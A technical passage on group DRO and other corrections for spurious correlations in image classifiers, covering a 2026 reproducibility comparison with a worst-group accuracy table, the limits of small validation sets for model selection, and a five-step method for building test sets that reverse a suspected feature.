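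A modest training score is not always a problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with group DRO and early stopping on Waterbirds. It got only 74.2% of its worst group's training images right, but its worst-group test accuracy was 86.0%, higher than with the strong penalty.

On PovertyMap, group DRO may have given more weight to some regions because they were hard to predict. It did no better than ERM even on known groups, and the label is a number, so a region with more variable wealth could have the highest loss. The published scores are not enough to confirm this, but someone with the data could check by comparing each region's loss with the variance of its labels.

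### A 2026 comparison with very small groups

The rarest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and more than a thousand examples in CelebA and MNLI. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO under harder conditions. Most tasks used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group.

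Each of these tasks had two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the spurious feature was evenly split in one class and had the 98% imbalance only in the other. The Squares task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. In Smiling it was the opacity of a watermark, in Blond it was gender, and in Camelyon17 it was the hospital's colour cast. The ninth dataset, Follicles, contained 1,507 microscope images in their original proportions, where the size of a follicle is a misleading sign of its maturity.

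Delzer and Bender trained one ERM network per dataset and then tried to correct it with each method, so they applied group DRO to an already biased network instead of training a new one. The "edited images" column shows results for Bender and colleagues' method, which creates counterexamples with a generative model. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Edited images |
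|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
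| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Group DRO improved on the ERM network in eight of the nine cases. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 48% across all nine, compared with 22% for ERM, 36% for last-layer retraining and 63% for edited images. Delzer and Bender conclude that group DRO generally corrects more than last-layer retraining but less than the best methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. Group DRO was also slow, often needing several hundred passes through the data and sometimes over a thousand.

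The comparison favours edited images in one respect, because the teacher that checked the edits was a network trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender also helped to develop the image-editing method. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse training images, only 32 of them in most tasks. The ERM network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. Last-layer retraining achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the ERM network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

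In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender also repeated some tests with inferred group labels. They made maps of the image regions that influenced the network's predictions and grouped similar maps together. This worked well for Squares but failed completely for Blond. On the symmetric Smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender think such reversals most likely happen because two validation images per rare group are too few to choose a model reliably.

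### Choosing a model with validation data

Two validation images from a group are too few to compare networks reliably. If one network is right on 80% of the group and another on 50%, and their errors are independent, the better network scores higher on two images only 56% of the time. They tie 33% of the time, and the worse one wins the remaining 11%. Choosing among dozens of settings makes this worse, because some poor network will probably get both images right by luck. With about 60 images from the group, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

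Average validation accuracy avoids the problem of having few images in some groups, but it hides the failure. In the reproducibility study, the ERM network for the symmetric Camelyon17 task had a validation accuracy of 99.0%. On a test set with the same number of images from each group, its accuracy was only 55.3%, little better than guessing.

Validation data from the training environments can reveal memorisation, since they contain new examples from the same groups. They can also help to choose the regularisation strength, number of training steps and constant $C$, as long as someone has labelled the groups and each has enough examples. If the groups contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, worst-group validation accuracy will be higher for networks that rely less on the correlation.

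Validation data from the training environments cannot reveal a spurious feature that helps in all of them, such as colour in Colored MNIST. Tuning more carefully on this data makes the chosen network more certain to rely on colour.

Validation sets with many exceptions also make published results look easier to reproduce than they are. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for spurious correlations use group-labelled data to choose their settings, even methods that train without group labels. They argue that anyone who has such data should also train on it. In their experiments, they chose the penalty strength using half of the validation set, then retrained the last layer on the whole set. This uses scarce examples sensibly, as long as a separate test set remains for the final score.

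When no validation data break the correlation, one can still compare networks by how much their predictions change when only the suspected feature changes. A reasonable rule is to decide in advance how much validation accuracy to give up, then pick the network within that limit that responds least to the feature. In the log-loss version of Colored MNIST, the limit would have to be at least 10 points on average, because the shape rule gets 75% accuracy in training and the colour rule gets 85%. A limit of two or three points would exclude every network that ignores colour.

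### Building a test set that reverses the feature

Reversing a suspected feature can expose a failure that removing it does not. The Waterbirds network trained without exceptions to the correlation between bird and background scored 94% on grey backgrounds, but only 38.4% when the background could contradict the bird. Testing it only on grey backgrounds would have made it look safe.

Removal can also introduce a new clue. In images with a 0 or 1 in the top half, blanking out that half leaves fewer white pixels, which makes the image look more like a 1 than a 0. Random replacement avoids this, but a randomly chosen background will still sometimes agree with the label.

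It is more informative to measure accuracy separately on images where the feature agrees with the label and on images where it disagrees. If these accuracies are $A$ and $D$, the accuracy in an environment where the feature agrees at a rate $a$ is

$$aA + (1-a)D,$$

provided that nothing else changes. A made-up classifier with $A = 98\%$ and $D = 60\%$ would get 96% right at the 95% agreement of Waterbirds, 79% with random backgrounds and 62% at 5% agreement. If the classes differ in accuracy, one can do the calculation for each class and then average the results in the proportions expected in use.

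A test set of this kind can be put together in five steps:

1. Collect real exceptions first, such as waterbirds photographed on land. They are more convincing than edited images because they contain no traces of editing.
2. If there are too few, swap the suspected feature between images with different labels, for example by exchanging their backgrounds.
3. As a control, swap the feature between images with the same label. If accuracy drops here too, the editing itself is part of the problem.
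4. Look for accidental correlations in the result. In the reproducibility study, a black bar from one hospital appeared only in images of one class, and the background colour in the Blond task also seemed to correlate with the label.
5. Include at least 60 or so exceptions for each label, and use none of them to choose the model.

If $A$ and $D$ are about equal but accuracy in a real new environment is still low, the network is failing for a reason unrelated to this feature, and the test can be repeated for the next suspected feature. If $D$ is much lower than $A$ even though the network does well on every training group, more regularisation or longer training is unlikely to close the gap. The exceptions that revealed the problem are then more useful as a guide to what data to collect. More examples like them, with group labels, would give group DRO a mixture in which the feature's correlation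 with the label cancels out, and would give last-layer retraining a balanced set to learn from.
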